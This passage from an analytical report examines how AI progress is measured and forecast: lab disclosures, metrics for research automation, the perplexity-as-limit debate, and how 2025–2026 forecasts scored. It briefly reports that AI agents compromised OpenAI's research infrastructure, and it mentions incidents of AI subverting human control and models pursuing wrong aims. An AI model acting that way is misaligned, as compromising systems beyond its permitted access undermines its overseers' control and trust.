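Part of this gap is the time it takes to finish and check a product, but safety decisions also affect it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.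 The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Google, as mentioned above, at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to trusted cyber defenders.

Suppose that the best internal models keep gaining 14 ECI points a year, but every company holds its new models back for six months. The best public score would stay flat for those six months and then jump by 7 points when the models came out, even though internal progress was steady. If companies instead paused training, internal progress would slow at once, but public scores could keep rising for months as companies released models they had already finished.

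Total computing use would not have revealed OpenAI's August restriction either. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

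### What OpenAI's figures measure

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, sorted the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. The table shows its main estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September dollar amounts are calculated back from the reported growth rates.

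| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours completed without human help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours completed without human help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher | About $1,480 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | About $11,200 (September) | $23,000 |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks from researchers' real work as successes or failures, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for its comparison of March and October, so the new rates shouldn't be joined to the September charts.

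OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August, so a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. A change in the mix can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work.

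METR's formula allows a rough comparison between these rates and the time horizon. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, the curve through the March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and the curve through the October figures crosses it at about 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, compared with a reported 3.6 months on METR's test, where the best models' horizon had reached a working week. Each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks changed, but the comparison suggests that agents' unaided work inside OpenAI was well behind their test results and improving more slowly.

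In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition requires human direction, so a system could meet it with a lot of help. The evidence above shows that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

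Dollar figures for agent use measure spending, which OpenAI calculates at the prices it charges customers, not at its own computing costs. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found very fast growth by this measure. But OpenAI said the increase can reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more activity. A jump in spending can still be a sign of a new model. Willison (2026) guessed that a steep rise in late July occurred when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, internal spending rose over a month before the release, but OpenAI published the chart only in September, so outsiders got little advance notice.

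OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the company has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. The ratio would rise if agents took twice as long to do the same job.

OpenAI's listed output measures include lines of code, experiments and a capability score called OpenAI ECI, but only the capability score measures how good the models are. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power to run them. Task success is closer to useful output than any of the spending figures, although a completed task may do nothing to improve a model. Researchers also posted fewer questions in an internal technical support channel, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance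 had dropped. This is a more modest sign of automation, since agents were probably answering those questions.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by keeping the task fixed, so that changes in what people delegate cannot affect the result. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it covers one task that is easy to score.

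### Measuring how far research is automated

Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a broader set of metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). They argue that benchmarks show whether AI could do research tasks but are little guide to how much it does in practice. Their metrics therefore also cover spending, staff, researchers' time, the use of AI in important decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. OpenAI's discovery in July would presumably count as such an incident.

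Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing power among different uses. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 units and uses 50 to serve customers, 40 to run experiments, 5 to train its next model and 5 to run research agents. A year later it has 200 units and uses 30 of them to run research agents. An outsider who can estimate only the total would see it double but miss the sixfold growth in computing power for automated research.

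Capital share is the part of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. If a researcher costs an employer $3,000 a day and uses agents costing $600 a day, the median at OpenAI in mid-August, agents account for 17% of the combined cost. At October's median of $2,400, they account for 44%. A full calculation would also include the chips used for experiments and training. The share would then rise if chips became more expensive, a company started a larger training run, or computing was wasted.

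Records of how researchers spend their time show where the bottlenecks are. If a ten-day project takes five days of coding and five days of other work, and agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times, and coding falls from half of the researcher's time to 9%. Counting lines of code would greatly exaggerate the gain. Time records would show that further progress depends on choosing problems and judging results. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did.

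The time spent on a type of work can change for reasons unrelated to automation, though. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, which the company linked to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together for reasons like this. They also suggest that companies could report sensitive figures, such as compute distribution, to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Forecasters would then lose the detail about each company, but no single company could shape the series by choosing when to publish.

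### When progress counts as accelerated

Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the thresholds for automated AI research can depend on the pace of progress. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its highest such threshold partly as achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

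In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common threshold that they think would cover the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The procedure is to quantify AI progress, fit a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. Nobody has to show that automation caused the acceleration, so the threshold is easier to apply, but a glut of new chips could also trigger it.

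The baseline is hard to choose because the threshold depends on which years it covers. Epoch AI estimated that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024. If the later pace is 14 points a year, the earlier one was a little over 7. A threshold of twice the earlier pace would be just under 15 points a year, which progress has almost reached, while a threshold of twice the later pace would be 28, which is a long way off. The choice of measure matters too, because Epoch AI's same analysis estimated an acceleration of only 40% in METR's time horizon.

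A company that updates its baseline every year can miss a large cumulative speedup. If progress speeds up by half each year, it never reaches twice the previous year's rate, even though after two years it is 2.25 times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but someone has to justify the choice of years.

A rule for detecting a break must also specify how far above the trend a model has to be. Claude Fable 5.2 was above the ECI trend but within its 90% interval, so a rule based on that interval would not have counted it as a break. Waiting for two or three more models would give a firmer answer, but by then any acceleration would have been under way for months.

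### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist argued on 22 November that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers can measure it earlier in development, after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before they use reinforcement learning to improve its problem-solving.

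If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always splits its probability equally between two tokens has a perplexity of 2. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematics problems once the loss reached about 0.76. By the formula above, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

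Loss is useful to forecasters because publicity cannot change it, the test text is private, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. But a model's loss doesn't show what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

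Pachocki wanted companies to use loss and other measurements to set common limits. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

OpenAI's own data show that loss alone is not enough to track AI capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. The ECI rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, and anyone following only the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. The shape of the loss curve may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and admits that the test text is small.

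### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve, going back to the first Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compared losses with the company's internal capability index. Anthropic built that index by adding its own benchmarks to Epoch AI's method, so its scores don't match the public ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the main examples.

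| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, because the loss was measured before reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Because each company tests on its own code, only the slopes of their loss curves can be compared directly across companies, not the losses themselves.

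Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that a developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. The loss even becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a single token that occurs in the test text. Ivanov gives the example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, of a model that never produces the letter Z but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

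Kaplan still worried that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong aims. Anthropic has some evidence that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents. The shift would also make loss a less reliable indicator of capability for forecasters, just as people began tracking it.

Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fitted equation was

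ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

and c came out at 6.9 points a year. So models with the same loss still improved by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point annual gain at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which answers one objection to OpenAI's test. It may not carry over to closed models. At OpenAI, the share of progress that came from pretraining has changed so much since 2023 that no fixed correction would have worked.

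### Who decides what to publish

Companies choose which internal figures to release, usually with a purpose in mind. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its September data the same weekend that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid automation supported that call, and it also suits a company that wants to impress investors and recruits. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but OpenAI might not have published them so readily if they had shown agents failing.

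Some disclosures deserve extra credit because they help the company's competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic revealed similar information in its reply. Disclosure can also correct mistaken public estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less, and that people tended to overestimate the amount. His statement is useful because training compute is missing for many recent closed models, but an upper limit for "most" models doesn't give a figure for any one of them.

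Outsiders can rarely check such statements. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on limits provides for outside verification, while Kaplan's reply raises the idea of placing evaluators inside the companies. Access alone may not be enough, since METR had it for its study of Anthropic's research and readers still received a heavily redacted report. Companies may also stop publishing their figures. OpenAI gave no date for its next update, and if the figures stop, forecasters won't know whether progress stalled or became too sensitive to reveal.

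Until outside checks improve, changes in one company's results, measured the same way over time, deserve more trust than their absolute levels or comparisons between companies. Forecasters can partly test these results once the company releases the model. If Anthropic releases its November model, for example, Epoch AI can score it on public benchmarks, and forecasters can check whether the jump on Anthropic's private index was real.

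## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Anyone can check a public forecast once its date has passed, unlike a company's internal figures, which outsiders can rarely check. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasters have few resolved forecasts to learn from. The first sizeable batch came due at the end of 2025, and many more come due at the end of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2025

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey they ran for the website AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They recruited 421 participants, mainly through Twitter and a mailing list. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that most participants already expected a lot from AI. Nearly three quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

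The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column scores them as in the first section, with "nothing will change" as the baseline, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one worse than the baseline scores below 0.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
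| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, underestimated revenue by nearly half, and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Some of the starting values were out of date, which inflates the scores slightly. For example, the organisers didn't know that US government testers had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45% on Cybench. With 45% as the starting value, the Cybench score drops to 0.46.

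"No change" is also a weak baseline for numbers that rise this fast, and a trend is fairer. The best OSWorld score doubled from 12.2% to 24.5% between April and the end of 2024. Continuing at that pace along an S-shaped curve gives about 54% for the end of 2025, so the forecasters' 60% was closer to the outcome. This comparison is rough because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July. On RE-Bench, a straight line through the scores of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 1.4, and the forecasters were closer there too.

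Extending the existing trend predicted revenue more accurately than the median forecast did. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million to a projected $1 billion in about 15 months. The organisers had printed these figures next to the question. Extending both rates to December 2025 gives a combined revenue of roughly $25 billion, and the median forecast scores −1.6 against that baseline.

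A mistake about dates may explain much of the error. Multiplying the starting figure of $4.7 billion by 3.4 gives the median forecast of $16 billion, but most of that starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, so the forecast needed to cover 16 months of growth instead of 12. Epoch AI thinks the outdated figure explains only part of the error, because revenue also grew faster than before, by about 4.8-fold during 2025. The trend is also easier to identify in hindsight, since anyone looking only at OpenAI's figures for June and August 2024 would have seen hardly any growth.

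Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, which is fairly good, but only 58% did on revenue.

The forecasters' written reasons explain their other errors. Many who underestimated the Cybench score thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. Those who overestimated public concern expected job losses and safety worries to alarm people. The best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold during the year, while the share of Americans who called technology the top problem rose by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

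The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the outcomes depended partly on OpenAI's rating system, which the company rewrote in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that this had made the weapons question impossible to resolve.

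### Todd's review of 18 months

The survey's respondents were enthusiasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of people and concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

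Many of the formal forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters earned the title by forecasting accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

| Forecast | Who | Predicted | What happened |
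|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours | On course in October |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
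| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts missed badly, and he was more bullish than most of the panel. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, though on an S-shaped curve it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

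Extrapolating the time horizon worked only for forecasters who picked the right trend. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. It would reach 2.2 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and 7.7 hours if it doubled every four. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, which is close to the slower trend, while Todd's prediction of 6 hours is closer to the faster one.

The second mistake was avoidable. On the S-shaped curve, FrontierMath scores rose by about 3.5 units between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Another nine months at that pace gives 89% for September 2026, against the actual 94%, while a straight line through the percentages gives only about 68%. The close match is partly luck, because the starting score of 2% rests on very few solved problems. Todd also didn't have the year-end result when he made his forecast.

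Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

However, one reason to discount the review's headline is that Todd wrote it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts had months left to run. A December forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as early as July, if the actual figure has already passed it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Any review done before the deadline will therefore find the underestimates first.

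Revenue is the clearest case. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was already too low in July, but combined revenue was only about $105 billion in October, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. If revenue grew 4.8-fold again, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $146 billion by the end of 2026. If it ends the year below $118 billion, the superforecasters will have been closer than that trend. Todd's own median was $225 billion for all frontier companies, which he admits may be too high. The superforecasters look worst in his review, but their revenue forecast could easily turn out to be more accurate than his.

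The comparison between groups is also loose because nobody asked company leaders the panel's questions, so Todd had to judge them from public remarks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says that company leaders see new systems first but have an incentive to exaggerate. It also says that superforecasters know less about AI, and that 33 of them surveyed in 2022 made predictions about training compute that soon proved wrong.

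People who write scenarios usually grade their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored *AI 2027*, their widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had described, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The original estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, so the grade depends a good deal on the scoring method. They forecast $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, close to the actual $20 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Their prediction was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5.

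### A model with a published backtest

People rarely say exactly how they arrived at a forecast, so it is hard to learn which signals helped them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wrote down a full method in February 2025. It has two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(k × rating + m)))

The first step fits a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of models that were the best available at release. The second fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The forecast for a benchmark in January 2026 takes the expected rating from the line and uses the curve to convert it into a score.

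The team compared this method with five alternatives. Some started from training compute instead of the release date, some replaced the Arena rating with a combined score from other benchmarks, and some skipped that middle step. For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) for frontier models, in percentage points.

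| Starting from | No middle step | Through Arena rating | Through combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The best method used only release dates and past test results, so it is a careful version of the persistence baseline. Replacing the date with training compute made it worse, with a score of −0.28. One likely reason is that the release date also reflects better algorithms, which a FLOP count does not capture. I would be cautious about the exact ranking because each group contained only a few frontier models, and the six benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not the agent tasks that the team later forecast.

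Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on the Arena rating because nearly every frontier model has one. They predicted that in January 2026, agents running on the team's own simple software would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents anywhere would solve 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed a large gap, solving about 33% with the simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

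The best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the second prediction was 6 points too high. Assuming no change from 62.2% would have been 19 points too low, which gives the model a score of 0.67. The model did about as well as the median respondent in the AI Digest survey, who was 7 points too high on the same question. The 80.9% result is not a test of the 54% prediction, which applies only to new models running on the same simple software with the same limits.

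The team had warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. The 87% forecast was still too high, possibly because the fitted curve can rise to 100%. Epoch AI thinks 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. Scaling the forecast to that ceiling gives 78% to 83%, which is about right, although a lower ceiling would also have changed the fitted curve.

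### Whether forecasters follow the news

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was still open, so we can compare forecasts made before and after the news. o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30 points below the eventual result, and the median from after it was around 10 points above. A forecast that repeated o3's score would have been 17 points too low. The news was a test result and not just publicity, and it made forecasts much better even though people overreacted to it.

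The release of ChatGPT was closer to pure publicity, and forecasts moved a long way around that time. 80,000 Hours reports that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought forward their median date for machines that can do every task by 13 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, according to The Decoder. That year began months before ChatGPT came out and also included the release of GPT-4, so ChatGPT can't account for the whole shift.

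AGI has not arrived by the site's definition, so nobody can score those dates yet, but one smaller question in the researchers' survey can be scored. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and in 2023 they expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could do this by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. The 2023 forecast was still too late, but its error was at most half that of the 2022 forecast.

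In 2025 the forecast dates moved later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, says the Metaculus date went from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. He attributes this mostly to technical doubts. Reasoning models had improved less outside mathematics and programming than people had hoped, and much of their gain came from longer thinking time, which was too expensive to keep multiplying. GPT-5 added to the doubts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress.

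Progress in 2026 then beat most forecasts, so the 2025 shift to later dates looks like a mistake, at least for mathematics and programming. But the Metaculus question also requires skill with robots, which have lagged behind, so the later date could still prove more accurate. Expectations have since risen again. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that between the first and eighth rounds of LEAP, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38% to 53%.

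The effect of DeepSeek-R1 is harder to isolate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared the Metaculus date 15 working days before and after each of 47 model releases. The date shifted by similar amounts around open-weight and closed models, although the open-weight ones were further behind the frontier. This may mean that forecasters react to a release whether or not it advances the frontier. But the periods overlap heavily. The one for R1 begins only days after the release of DeepSeek's V3, and GPT-5 came out two days after another OpenAI model. Of the three releases, only ChatGPT has a period that doesn't overlap with another release's.

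Bond prices are no use for tracking AI capability until researchers can agree on which way yields should move, although government bond investors might be less excitable than volunteer forecasters on Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US bonds fell around the time of 30 major AI releases, mainly those where the Metaculus date moved closer. Simple theory predicts the opposite, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Björkegren found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones, and that the direction of the Metaculus shift made no meaningful difference.

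### How few tests there are

Past test results, extended along an S-shaped curve, have the best forecasting record of any signal so far. They gave useful forecasts for OSWorld and FrontierMath, and they were the basis of the most accurate method in the 38-model backtest. Revenue trends did reasonably well for 2025, but the result for 2026 is not yet known. No method forecast public concern better than assuming it would stay the same.

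This record contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, so getting all five roughly right is not much harder than getting one right. The survey, the scenario and the February 2025 model all overshot on SWE-bench Verified, but that is one benchmark in one year. The survey and the scenario, *AI 2027*, are also not fully independent, because Lifland helped to run one and write the other. Nearly all the resolved forecasts cover the two years after reasoning models appeared, when forecasts of fast progress tended to be right. None of them tests how these methods perform when progress slows, and none uses web searches, job postings or chip sales to predict a benchmark score.
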